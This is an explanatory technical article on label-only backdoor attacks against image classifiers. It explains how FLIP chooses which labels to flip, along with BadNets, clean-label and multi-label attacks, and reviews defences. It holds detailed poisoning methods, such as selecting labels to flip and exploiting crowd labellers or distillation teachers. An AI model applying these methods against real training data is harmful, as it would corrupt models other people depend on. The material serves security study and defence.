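# Label-only backdoor attacks on image classifiers: FLIP, related attacks and defences

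## What a backdoor is and how an attack through labels is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in the classifier and that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a classifier that reliably recognises trucks might label a photograph of a truck "deer" when someone lays a faint wave of lighter and darker stripes over it. Without the wave, it labels the photograph "truck", and on ordinary pictures it is about as accurate as a model without a backdoor. Truck is the source class, whose pictures the attacker wants misread, and deer is the target class, which the attacker wants the model to output instead. The wave can be very weak. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured one that changes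 951 of the 1,024 pixels in a small picture, none by more than 6 steps on a scale of 255.

Most published backdoors require the attacker to alter the training pictures. In a label-only attack, which some papers call a clean-image attack, the attacker changes some of the labels but none of the pictures. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduced one called FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison) and reported that it succeeded on 99.4% of triggered pictures after changing 2% of the labels in a standard dataset.

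### Training, and the usual way to corrupt it

A classifier learns from pictures, each paired with a label naming its class. The training procedure runs the model on a batch of pictures, computes a number (the loss) that measures how much its predictions disagree with the labels, and adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over the whole set many times. The procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct. Learning any pattern that connects pictures to labels lowers the loss, so the model tends to learn such patterns regardless of who put them there.

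In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) turned this into what is now the standard method. They copied a random selection of training pictures, stamped the trigger on the copies, gave them the label they wanted the model to output, and added them to the training set. For handwritten digits, one of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the original pictures are always dark. They tested all 90 combinations of a true digit and a different target digit. In the worst case, the model failed to give the target label to 0.09% of the digits with the trigger. The error on digits without the trigger rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

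Their second test used photographs of American traffic signs. A yellow square the size of a Post-it note made the model classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Users normally check a finished model by testing it on pictures held back from training. Those pictures don't contain the trigger, so the backdoor stays inactive and the test score looks fine. In the digit model, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that seemed to respond only to the trigger. Their attacker was a contractor who trained the model for the user, and in some runs they had to change the training settings as well as the data, which an attacker who only supplies data can't do.

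### Images, labels, or both

Earlier attacks left conspicuously mislabelled pictures in the dataset, such as a stop sign with a yellow square on it labelled "speed limit". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) raised this objection in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and proposed what is now known as a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters pictures but leaves their labels correct. They distorted the pictures so that they still looked plausible to a person but were hard for a model to classify, which pushed the model towards the trigger as the easier clue.

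*A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) adds a weak signal to some of the target-class images and leaves their labels correct. The signal is a gradual brightness ramp for digits and a sine wave for traffic signs. FLIP later used the same kind of sine wave as a trigger. The paper also explains why keeping the labels correct makes the attack harder. If an image of a 4 with a ramp over it is labelled "4", the model can learn to recognise the digit without learning the ramp, because the digit already explains the label. With a 7 labelled "4", only the ramp explains the label.

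In Barni and colleagues' experiments with 4 as the target, altering 20% of the fours in training caused 23% of the other digits to be classified as 4 when they carried the ramp. Altering 40% raised that to 69%, and using a stronger ramp at test time than in training raised it further to 92%. Barni and colleagues compared the percentages they needed with the 1–4% of corrupted samples that had sufficed for an earlier attack with wrong labels. But their percentages are shares of one digit class out of ten, and 40% of the fours is only about 4% of the training set. If the earlier figure is a share of the whole set, the gap is much narrower than it looks.

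*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need more altered pictures and succeed less often. *Narcissus* (2022) describes one exception, a clean-label attack that inserts altered examples amounting to 0.05% of the training set and steers pictures from arbitrary classes to the target class.

| What the attacker controls | Training images | Training labels | A typical corrupted example |
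|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | Some carry the trigger | Wrong on those images | A truck with the wave over it, labelled "deer" |
| Images only (clean-label) | Some altered | All correct | A deer with the wave over it, labelled "deer" |
| Labels only | All untouched | Some wrong | An ordinary truck, labelled "deer" |

The table covers only training. In all three rows, the attacker must also get the trigger onto an input once the model is in use, which is why the US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists control of both training and testing data as a requirement for backdoor attacks of this kind. Its taxonomy has a category for attackers who cannot change labels but none for attackers who can change only labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), has the same gap. It groups attacks by whether the label on a poisoned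 example is right or wrong, but it defines every poisoned example as a picture with the trigger already applied, so an unaltered picture of a truck labelled "deer" fits neither group.

Attacks that use wrong labels are much older than backdoors in neural networks. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) studied them in support vector machines, classifiers that separate classes with a boundary, with spam filtering and intrusion detection as motivation. In this older kind of label flipping, the attacker wants the model to misclassify ordinary inputs and uses no trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) classifies such attacks as "training-only" because the attacker does not need to do anything after training.

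Making a model misread trucks only when the wave is present is much harder than making it misread trucks in general. An attacker can cause the general error by labelling trucks as deer in the training data, and the error then shows up on any test set that contains trucks. To create the backdoor, the attacker has to teach the model to respond to the wave even though no training picture contains it.

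This is why people thought models trained on clean images were safe. In the usual attack, the wave and the label "deer" occur together, and the model learns the connection. If the pictures don't contain the wave, there is no connection to learn. Jha and colleagues describe this as the general belief, and it had some experimental support. When they trained a model on clean pictures labelled by a conventionally backdoored model, the new model did not inherit the backdoor. But the argument overlooks that the weights that determine how a model reacts to the wave are the same ones it uses on ordinary pictures, and every wrong label changes them. Randomly chosen wrong labels will mostly not change them in a way that helps an attacker. Only an experiment can show whether an attacker can choose labels that do.

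### CIFAR-10 and the two measures

Most of those experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, both sets are divided equally among ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks are left out of both "automobile" and "truck", so a flipped label in this dataset is unambiguously false.

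The corruption rate is the number of flipped labels divided by the number of training labels. In CIFAR-10, 1,000 flips give a rate of 2% and 1,500 give 3%. The rate does not show which labels were flipped, which can matter. For example, 1,000 flips confined to truck images would mislabel a fifth of those images.

Two numbers describe how well an attack worked. Write f(x) for the class that the model assigns to picture x, and T(x) for the same picture with the trigger applied. Then:

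clean accuracy = (test images where f(x) is the correct class) / (all test images)

attack success rate = (source-class test images where f(T(x)) is the target class) / (all source-class test images)

The papers abbreviate accuracy on clean test images as CTA or CA, and the attack's success rate on images with the trigger as PTA or ASR. For an attack on one CIFAR-10 class, CTA is measured on 10,000 test images and PTA on 1,000.

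Suppose a test set holds 400 pictures, 100 each of trucks, deer, dogs and cats. The model classifies 368 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 368/400, or 92%. The attacker then adds the wave to the 100 truck pictures, and the model classifies 93 of them as deer, 5 as trucks and 2 as dogs. The attack success rate is 93/100, or 93%. The two pictures classified as dogs are errors, but they don't count as successes because the attacker's target label is deer.

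The success rate depends on which pictures are in the denominator. Abbasi and colleagues calculate it over the whole test set, not just a source class. Suppose all 400 pictures carry the wave, and the model still classifies 95 of the deer as deer but no dogs or cats as deer. Their formula then gives (93 + 95)/400, or 47%, for the same model and backdoor. It also counts the 95 correctly classified deer as successful attacks.

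An attacker needs both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. A model that labels every image "deer" has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy on the invented set is 25%, so nobody would deploy it. A model trained on correct labels has excellent clean accuracy but no backdoor. Raising one measure usually lowers the other, because each additional flipped label strengthens the backdoor but also adds a little false information about ordinary pictures. Jha and colleagues therefore plot clean accuracy against attack success rate as the number of flips grows, and count one attack as stronger than another when its curve keeps both high.

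Clean accuracy is an average over classes, so it can hide a large drop in one of them. In the traffic-sign experiments in *BadNets*, a backdoor triggered by a small picture of a bomb lowered average accuracy on clean signs from 90.0% to 87.1%, which Gu and colleagues considered comparable to the model without the backdoor. Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked only the average might have missed this drop and accepted the model.

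The success rate also needs a baseline, because honest models make mistakes too. Dey and Islam trained a model on entirely correct CIFAR-10 labels, put the trigger on the test pictures of the source class, and counted how many came out as the target. For trucks and deer the answer was 0.1%, one truck in a thousand, and Jha and colleagues got the same figure in their own run with no flips. For dogs and cats it was 6.1%. Dogs look like cats at this resolution, and 61 in a thousand go astray with no attacker anywhere near the data. (Dey and Islam call this the clean-label floor. The name refers to the labels the model trained on and has nothing to do with clean-label attacks.)

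Success rates on different pairs of classes can be compared only if the baseline, the natural error rate, is known for each pair. A defence that brings the success rate down to 6% has removed everything the attack added on dog-to-cat, but on truck-to-deer 6% is still about sixty times the natural error rate.

### Who supplies the labels

All of this assumes an attacker who can set labels but cannot alter pictures. Jha and colleagues describe two situations where that could be the case. In the first, the owner of the pictures pays crowd workers to label them. ImageNet's more than 14 million pictures were labelled this way through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anonymous workers do small tasks for small fees. Honest workers make many errors, so a wrong label is not suspicious in itself, and Jha and colleagues argue that a colluding group could easily slip in false ones. They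 base this argument on how such platforms work and did not run the attack on one.

In the second situation, the labels come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a user downloads a trained "teacher" model, has it label clean pictures, and trains a smaller "student" model on those labels. The teacher's publisher therefore controls the label of every picture the student sees. The publisher also has finer control than a crowd worker, who must pick a single class for each picture (a hard label). A teacher can return a soft label, a list of weights over all the classes that sums to one, which can mark a picture as mostly truck and slightly deer.

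## Relabelling photographs that already contain the trigger: the multi-label attack of 2023

A label-only attack is much easier when some of the training photographs already contain the trigger. The attacker finds those photographs and gives them wrong labels, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with those labels during ordinary training. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Clean-Image Backdoor*, built such an attack for classifiers that give each photograph several labels. Their trigger is a combination of everyday objects, such as a person, a car and a traffic light in the same picture.

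### Several labels on one photograph

Unlike a CIFAR-10 classifier, which picks one class out of ten, a multi-label classifier predicts whether each of K categories, such as person, car or handbag, is present in a photograph. The label of a training photograph is therefore a row of ones and zeros, y = (l₁, l₂, ..., l_K), with a 1 for each category that the photograph contains. In MS-COCO, which has about 122,000 photographs, K is 80, and no photograph contains more than 18 of the categories.

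A multi-label model's answers depend on one another. AI Singapore's *Clean-image Backdoor*, a plain-language summary of the attack, gives the example of a model that has recognised a traffic light and a pedestrian. The model then assigns a higher probability to a car, which usually appears in such scenes, but not to a handbag. A model trained for accuracy learns these regularities from the labels, and the attack adds a false regularity to the labels for it to learn in the same way.

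In a street photograph that shows a pedestrian, a car, a traffic light, a bus and a handbag, Chen and colleagues take the first three objects as the trigger. They describe three attacks, each of which changes the labels of every training photograph that contains all three objects. To hide the traffic light (object disappearing), the attacker changes the "traffic light" entry from 1 to 0. To make the model detect a truck that isn't there (object appearing), the attacker changes the "truck" entry from 0 to 1. To make the model mistake the car for a truck (object misclassification), the attacker sets "car" to 0 and "truck" to 1. Photographs missing at least one of the three trigger objects keep their correct labels, so the model should still detect a traffic light on an empty street.

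The attacker in this scenario is a company hired to label the pictures. It sees the photographs and their annotations but knows nothing about the model or the training procedure. Like Jha and colleagues, Chen and colleagues expect false labels to pass for ordinary mistakes. They cite a report that 30% of a Google dataset of emotions was severely mislabelled.

### Choosing the objects

Eighty object categories allow 2⁸⁰ combinations, about 10²⁴, but nearly all are useless as triggers because no photograph contains them. Chen and colleagues first drop combinations with too many objects, then those that occur in too few or too many photographs, and finally pick by hand the one that would do the most damage if misclassified. For a self-driving car, that might be a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light.

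This attacker can't add pictures and can relabel only photographs that already contain the combination, so the choice of trigger also limits the corruption rate. Chen and colleagues compared five combinations that have the same number of objects but occur in different numbers of photographs. The attack's success rate rose smoothly with the number of photographs, while overall accuracy held steady, and they concluded that relabelling 1.5% of the photographs was enough. But the five combinations also consist of different objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corruption rate.

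With 280 photographs relabelled for each combination, about 0.35% of the MS-COCO training set, the success rate fell as the combination grew from two objects to six. This happened because photographs that contain only part of the trigger keep their labels. A picture with a car and a traffic light but no person, for example, is still labelled "traffic light", so it trains the model to keep reporting traffic lights. If the hidden object is one of n objects in the trigger, 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 incomplete versions of the trigger include it. That is 1 for a pair, 3 for a trio and 31 for a group of six, and each version that occurs in the training set weakens the backdoor.

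The attacker must also decide which label to falsify. To hide an object, Chen and colleagues remove the label of the object least closely tied to the others in the trigger combination, since its absence looks least odd to anyone inspecting the labels. To invent an object, they add the label of the category that most often accompanies the trigger. They measure these ties by P(A|B), the probability that the candidate object A is present when the trigger B is. By that definition, the probability is 1 for every object in the trigger, so for hidden objects B presumably means the rest of the combination. Using this rule, they chose to hide the car in "person and car" and the traffic light in "person, car and traffic light".

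### How well it worked

Chen and colleagues tested the disappearing attack on MS-COCO and on two smaller collections, Pascal VOC 2007 and VOC 2012, which have 20 categories each. They trained two kinds of model. ML-Decoder uses attention to locate the image features for each label, and ML-GCN uses a graph of how labels relate to one another. In the table, the success rate is the share of photographs containing the trigger in which the backdoored model misses the target object. The figures in brackets give the same rate for a model trained on correct labels.

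| Dataset | Trigger | Hidden object | Photographs relabelled | ML-Decoder | ML-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 (9,900 photographs) | Person, car | Car | 5% | 88.1% (9.4%) | 93.8% (23.6%) |
| VOC 2012 (11,000) | Person, car | Car | 5% | 85.5% (10.4%) | 85.0% (27.8%) |
| MS-COCO (122,000) | Person, car, traffic light | Traffic light | 1.5% | 89.1% (9.6%) | 96.1% (36.6%) |

The paper's headline success rate of 98% is higher than any in the table because it is the highest value that one model reached at any point during training (98.2%, for ML-GCN on MS-COCO). A user would normally keep the version with the best accuracy on clean pictures, and those versions had success rates between 85.0% and 96.1%.

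The two numbers in each cell also have different denominators. Chen and colleagues counted successes only among photographs that the clean model had classified correctly. This sensibly avoids crediting the attack with ordinary errors, but it makes ML-GCN look more vulnerable than it is. On MS-COCO, the clean ML-GCN classified 63.4% of the trigger photographs correctly, and the attack succeeded on 96.1% of those, or about 61% of all photographs with the trigger. For ML-Decoder the figure is about 81%. By this count the attack did more damage to ML-Decoder, although Chen and colleagues call ML-GCN the more vulnerable of the two.

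The attack barely changed overall accuracy, which Chen and colleagues measured by mean average precision. This metric scores how well the model ranks photographs that contain a given category above those that don't, then averages the scores over all categories. It fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Like clean accuracy, though, it can hide a large drop in one category. When Xu, Yang and colleagues reran the attack on the two VOC collections in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), precision on the attacked category was about 73–75%, while the mean stayed above 91%.

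For the appearing and misclassification attacks, Chen and colleagues trained ML-Decoder on MS-COCO with false "truck" labels. They plot the progress of training and call the success rates satisfactory, but give no final figures. They also tried the method on more than 800,000 newswire stories, each of which can have several of 103 topic labels. They removed one label from stories with a particular set of three topics, relabelling 5% of the stories, and the attack succeeded 91.6% of the time.

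### Seven defences

Most backdoor defences were developed against attacks that stamp a pattern on the image, and several assume that such a pattern exists. Trigger synthesis searches for a small patch that would send any image to the same class. Chen and colleagues didn't run it, reasoning that their attack has no patch to find. STRIP overlays other images on a suspicious one and checks whether the prediction stays unusually constant. Chen and colleagues tried this on one photograph with 50 overlays and saw nothing unusual in the predictions for "traffic light", but a single photograph is weak evidence.

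The researchers also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an answer. For the hidden traffic light, the map highlighted the traffic light and not the person or the car, so it gave a defender no hint of the trigger. Activation clustering also failed to expose the attack. It sorts the training pictures of one category into two groups by the model's internal responses, and a small separate group suggests tampering. For the false trucks, the groups held 56% and 44% of the pictures, so neither was small enough to raise suspicion.

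Attempts to repair the model had mixed results. Further training on 5,000 clean photographs left the attack with a success rate of 65%. Removing neurons that respond weakly to clean pictures strengthened the backdoor and reduced accuracy, possibly because some of those neurons had learned from the incomplete versions of the trigger. Retraining the model to cope with transformed pictures, then transforming its inputs, cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 38% but also cut mean average precision from 90% to 70%.

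None of the seven compares the labels with what the photographs show, though that is the obvious check when the attacker has changed only the labels. *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification* (2024) proposes a defence designed for this attack, based on differences in how the model's weights converge during training.

### Green cars and jeans

Backdoors with naturally occurring triggers predate the multi-label attack. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) used the term "semantic backdoor" for a backdoor that responds to a feature of the scene and needs no editing of the picture. In federated learning, a server sends a shared model to many participants, each trains it on private data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates. In their attack, one malicious participant trained the shared model to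 classify certain CIFAR-10 cars as birds. The triggers were green paint (30 pictures in the dataset), racing stripes (21) and a vertically striped wall in the background (12).

A single malicious update brought the success rate to almost 100%, after which it slowly declined. But besides relabelling cars, the attacker controlled their own training procedure and scaled up their update a hundredfold so that it would survive the averaging. A single ordinary update trained on the relabelled cars did not plant the backdoor. In repeated attacks, an attacker who only relabelled cars needed to control 20% of the participants to match what the full method achieved with 1%.

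Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) came closer to a pure label attack in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*. They wanted images for research on backdoors triggered by real objects in front of the camera. Photographing such objects by hand is slow, and an earlier set of about 3,000 pictures had taken months, so they searched ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear beside others. They treated each object as a point in a network and each shared photograph as a link. Jeans, for example, were well connected in Open Images, where they appear with guitars, motorcycles, skateboards, horses and several other classes.

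Wenger and colleagues then gave each picture a single label and relabelled the ones that also contained the trigger. With 20% of the training pictures relabelled, the three Open Images triggers they tested had an average success rate of 68%, and clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. These results are weaker than those of Chen and colleagues, and they depended on choosing the classes and pictures in the training set, which an annotator cannot do. Still, the experiment shows that relabelling can plant a backdoor when each picture has only one label, provided the relabelled pictures contain the trigger.

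Wenger and colleagues excluded people and body parts as triggers because they turn up in photographs by accident and would set off the backdoor. Every trigger in the table above includes a person. A model that fails to detect cars whenever someone is standing nearby will fail on ordinary streets with no attacker present. That doesn't suit an attacker who wants to decide when the model fails, but it may suit others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants every car of a certain make to misclassify a particular advertisement as a stop sign, without having to alter the billboards.

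### When no photograph contains the trigger

Such an attacker would rather use a pattern of their own, like the faint wave over a truck, and apply it only when needed. The multi-label method can't do this. With one label per picture, the only combination of classes it can use as a trigger is a single class, and relabelling every truck would make the model misclassify trucks with or without the wave.

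Chen and colleagues met a similar limit when they wanted a trigger that rarely occurs in real life, a television beside a car. They had to paste televisions into the corners of car photographs as well as remove the label "car", so the attack no longer changed only labels. Its success rate was 91.8% with 4% of the training data poisoned.

Without the pasting, the method just relabels randomly chosen trucks as deer. Jha and colleagues tested this as a baseline for FLIP, and 1,000 such flips in CIFAR-10 gave a success rate of only 16%. A better attack using labels alone would need to identify which ordinary pictures, once mislabelled, change the model's response to a trigger that none of them contains.

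## How FLIP chooses which labels to flip

In principle, an attacker could find the best labels by trial and error. They would pick a set of labels, train a classifier on it, measure the clean accuracy and the attack success rate, and keep whichever set did best. Jha and colleagues write this ideal as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

choose labels y to maximise PTA(θ_y) + λ · CTA(θ_y)

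where θ_y = the weights that minimise the training loss on the clean pictures with labels y

PTA is the attack success rate, CTA is the clean accuracy, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives CTA relative to PTA. The attacker chooses the labels in the outer problem, and the user trains a model on them in the inner problem.

An attacker can't choose the labels by testing every possible set. CIFAR-10 has 10^50,000 of them, and testing one took Jha and colleagues about 40 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). The usual shortcut is to compute how a small change to each label would affect the result, then adjust all the labels to improve it. But the labels affect the result only through training, so the attacker would have to trace each label's influence back through the whole training run. In these experiments, a run made 200 passes through the data, or about 39,000 updates to the weights.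 The attacker would also need to know which pictures and which kind of network the user will train with. Jha and colleagues assume at first that the attacker knows both.

They first tried to replace the training run with a neural tangent kernel, a formula that approximates what a very wide network would learn. But the computing time grew with the square of the number of classes, so they could apply it only to problems with two classes. FLIP avoids the training run differently. The attacker trains a model with the backdoor, then looks for labels that make clean pictures push a model's weights in the same direction as the poisoned pictures pushed the backdoored model's weights.

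### Trajectory matching

The sequence of weights a model passes through during training is called its trajectory. If two models start from the same weights and receive the same updates, they end up identical, even if they were trained on different data. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact for dataset distillation, which aims to replace a large training set with a few synthetic images that teach a network nearly as much.

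Cazenavette and colleagues trained many networks on the real data and saved the weights after every pass. They then started a new network from one of these saved sets of weights, trained it for a few steps on the synthetic pictures, and measured how far its weights ended up from those the original network reached later in training. They adjusted the pixels of the synthetic pictures to shrink that distance. A network trained on 50 synthetic pictures per class reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 85% for the same kind of network trained on all 50,000 real pictures.

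FLIP uses this procedure, but the model to imitate has a backdoor, and the attacker adjusts the labels of real images instead of the pixels of synthetic ones.

### Training the expert models

The attacker first poisons the dataset in the conventional way, as in *BadNets*. Jha and colleagues added a copy of each of the 5,000 truck pictures in CIFAR-10, with the wave on it and the label "deer". The attacker then trains a model, called an expert model, on the original and added pictures. The user will train their own model, so the attacker uses the expert only as a record of training, saving a checkpoint (a copy of all its weights) at regular intervals.

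FLIP needs only a short record of the experts' training. Jha and colleagues trained their experts for 20 passes through the data, a tenth as many as the user's models, because later checkpoints drift away from the positions that the user's model will pass through. When FLIP used checkpoints with random weights, 1,000 flips produced a success rate of 12%, below the 16% from relabelling randomly chosen trucks. Training the expert for one pass raised FLIP's success rate to 85%. So the method depends on what the expert learns early in training about pictures or about the trigger.

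The attacker can't predict the random weights that the user's model will start from or the order in which it will train on the pictures. Jha and colleagues therefore trained 50 experts, each with its own starting weights and picture order, and drew checkpoints from all of them. Using one expert worked nearly as well.

### Matching one training step

The attacker now needs to label the clean pictures so that training on them reproduces the expert's movements. A hard label can't change gradually, so FLIP uses soft labels at this stage. For each picture, it stores one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the ten logits into weights that sum to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

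The logits start out higher for the correct class than for the others. If the correct class has a logit of 3 and the other nine have 0, the correct class gets 69% of the weight. With a logit of 10 it gets 99.96%. A high starting value keeps the soft labels close to the truth, so that at first only the poisoned pictures make the two training steps differ. But at very high values, changing a logit hardly changes the label, and the optimisation stalls. Jha and colleagues picked a value in between.

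The optimisation then repeats one comparison many times. FLIP picks a checkpoint at random, with weights θ_k, and takes a training step from it on a batch that includes trucks with the wave. This gives the weights θ_{k+1}. FLIP then goes back to θ_k and takes a step on the same batch with the wave removed from every picture and the soft labels in place of the original ones. This gives φ_{k+1}. The loss measures how far apart the two steps landed, relative to how far the expert moved:

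L = ‖θ_{k+1} − φ_{k+1}‖² / ‖θ_{k+1} − θ_k‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so each squared term is a sum of squared differences over all the weights. After each comparison, FLIP changes the logits slightly to reduce L, leaving the pictures and the saved weights unchanged.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The checkpoint is at (1.0, 2.0), and the expert's step on poisoned data moves it to (1.3, 2.4). The expert has moved by (0.3, 0.4), so the denominator of the loss is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The clean pictures with their correct labels would instead move the model from the checkpoint to (1.4, 2.1). This misses the expert's position by (−0.1, 0.3), so the loss is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. With adjusted soft labels, the same pictures move the model to (1.3, 2.3). The miss is now (0, 0.1), and the loss drops to 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. A step that left the weights unchanged would have a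 loss of 1.

The denominator keeps the early checkpoints from dominating the optimisation, since a model's weights move most at the start of training. For example, if the expert moved by only (0.03, 0.04) at a later checkpoint and the other step differed from it by (0, 0.01), the loss would again be 0.04.

The changes to the labels can be spread across many pictures. Slides from Jha and colleagues give an example with three pictures and two classes. The labels are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the expert's step and (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.3) in the matched step, so all three pictures' labels change.

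As Jha and colleagues describe the method, every clean picture has one soft label, but every truck appears twice in the expert's data, once unaltered and labelled "truck" and once with the wave added and labelled "deer". Without the wave, the two pictures are identical, so one soft label has to replace both labels. If all trucks were interchangeable, each would get the same mixture of truck and deer, and the attacker could not tell which labels to flip. The method can work only because some clean trucks are better substitutes than others for a truck with the wave.

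### One step or many

In the simplest form of training, each step multiplies the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) by a fixed step size and subtracts the result from the weights. Comparing the weights after one step then amounts to comparing gradients, because the starting point and the step size cancel out of FLIP's loss. The loss becomes ‖p − u‖²/‖p‖², where p is the gradient from the poisoned batch and u is the gradient from the clean batch with soft labels.

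FLIP is therefore less of a trajectory method than its origins suggest. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, describes gradient matching, which aligns individual steps, as the older technique and trajectory matching as its extension to longer stretches of training. Cazenavette and colleagues introduced the longer comparison because they suspected that small errors in single steps would accumulate over many training steps, and their experiments supported this. Jha and colleagues went back to a single step because it takes little computation. To adjust the labels, they need to trace the labels' influence through only one update.

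If the loss were zero at every step, a model that started from the expert's initial weights and trained on the soft labels would become an exact copy of the expert, including its backdoor. In practice the match is imperfect, so the model drifts away from the expert. Jha and colleagues expect, but don't prove, that the drift grows smoothly with the loss if training is "not too chaotic". The user's model also doesn't start from the expert's initial weights or receive the soft labels, so a low loss can't guarantee a backdoor. The attacker trains a model on the labels to find out whether they work.

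### From soft labels to flips

A crowd worker has to name one class, so in the last step FLIP converts the soft labels into hard ones. Changing every picture whose soft label has moved would be far too many changes, so FLIP ranks the pictures. In the notation of Dey and Islam, picture i has the correct label y_i, its logit for class c is ℓ_{i,c}, and its score is

s(x_i) = max over c ≠ y_i of ℓ_{i,c} − ℓ_{i,y_i}

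This is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. The attacker decides on a number of flips, m, takes the m pictures with the highest scores, and gives each one the label of its own highest-scoring wrong class. Here are three invented pictures, with three classes instead of ten:

| Picture | Truck logit | Deer logit | Ship logit | Score | Label if flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
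| A truck | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 | Deer |
| A ship | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3 | Truck |
| Another truck | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 − 3.0 = −1.6 | Ship |

With m = 1, FLIP changes only the label of the truck in the top row, to "deer". With m = 2, it also relabels the ship as "truck", although the attack is not aimed at ships. The truck in the bottom row has a negative score, meaning its soft label still favours the correct class, and FLIP changes its label only if m = 3.

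The score also determines the ratio between the wrong and correct classes' weights in a soft label. Because the softmax uses exponentials, a score of 1.5 means that the wrong class has e^1.5, or about 4.5, times the weight of the correct one.

Raising m favours the backdoor over clean accuracy, much as lowering λ does in the ideal problem. The scores do indicate which pictures matter, since flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pictures gave a much stronger attack than flipping those of random pictures or the lowest-scoring ones.

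Rounding discards much of the detail in the soft labels. With 1,500 flips, 97% of the pictures return to their correct labels, including any that the optimisation had marked as partly something else, and each flipped picture goes entirely to the wrong class. An attacker who can supply soft labels directly, such as the publisher of a teacher model, doesn't have to round them. Jha and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of rounding by penalising every departure from the true labels, so that the optimisation itself would settle on a small set of changes. The penalty made little difference. At 1,000 flips, the success rate was 99.5% without it and between 98.7% and 99.6% at every strength they tried.

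### Why labels can carry a trigger

None of this explains why suitable labels should exist, since the user's model never sees the wave during training. A simplified case, which is not part of Jha and colleagues' derivation, shows one way the model could still learn to respond to it.

Most image classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn picture x into a list of numbers h(x), its features. The last layer holds a list of weights w_c for each class c, and the score of that class is the product w_c · h(x), in which each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For such a layer, as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the weights of class c is

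(p_c − t_c) · h(x)

where p_c is the predicted probability of the class and t_c is 1 if the label names that class and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient is the prediction minus the label, multiplied by the features. Training moves the weights the opposite way.

Suppose the model gives a picture of a truck a 2% probability of being a deer. Training on it with the label "truck" changes the deer weights by only −0.02 times the picture's features, while the label "deer" changes them by +0.98 times the features. The "deer" label therefore raises the deer score of any picture with similar features, and it also moves the truck weights away from those features.

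The wave also shifts a picture's features in a particular direction, and other things may shift them the same way. For example, an ordinary photo of a truck in front of a fence or a corrugated wall might have features shifted slightly in that direction. If the attacker labels such photos "deer", training moves the deer weights in that direction too.

This can happen without ordinary trucks becoming deer. Imagine just two classes and two features, where the first feature measures how truck-like a picture is and the second measures stripes. Nine ordinary trucks have features (1, 0). A tenth leans slightly towards stripes and has (1, 0.5). The model gives each of them a 10% probability of being a deer, and the attacker labels the tenth one "deer". Leaving out the step size, the deer weights then move as follows:

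- The flipped truck contributes +0.9 × (1, 0.5) = (0.9, 0.45).
- The nine correctly labelled trucks contribute −0.1 × (1, 0) each, or (−0.9, 0) together.
- The sum is (0, 0.45).

The truck feature has cancelled out, leaving only the stripes, so an ordinary truck, with features (1, 0), has the same deer score as before. If the wave pushes a truck's features to (1, 2), its deer score rises by 2 × 0.45, or 0.9. One wrong label can balance nine correct ones because each picture changes the weights in proportion to the model's error on it, and the error on the mislabelled truck is nine times as large.

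The effect of a flip depends on which truck the attacker chooses. Flipping one of the plain trucks instead would have made the sum (0, −0.05) and lowered the deer score of a truck with the wave by 0.1. If the tenth truck had leaned the other way, with features (1, −0.5), flipping it would have lowered that score by 0.9. Trucks picked at random lean in all directions, so their effects largely cancel.

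So far this covers a single update. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved a related result about a network at the end of training. It requires that the training procedure penalise large weights in the last layer and that the weights have settled. The score that the network gives to class c on a new picture is then a sum over all the training pictures:

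score of class c = Σ_i α_{i,c} · (h(x_i) · h(x_new))

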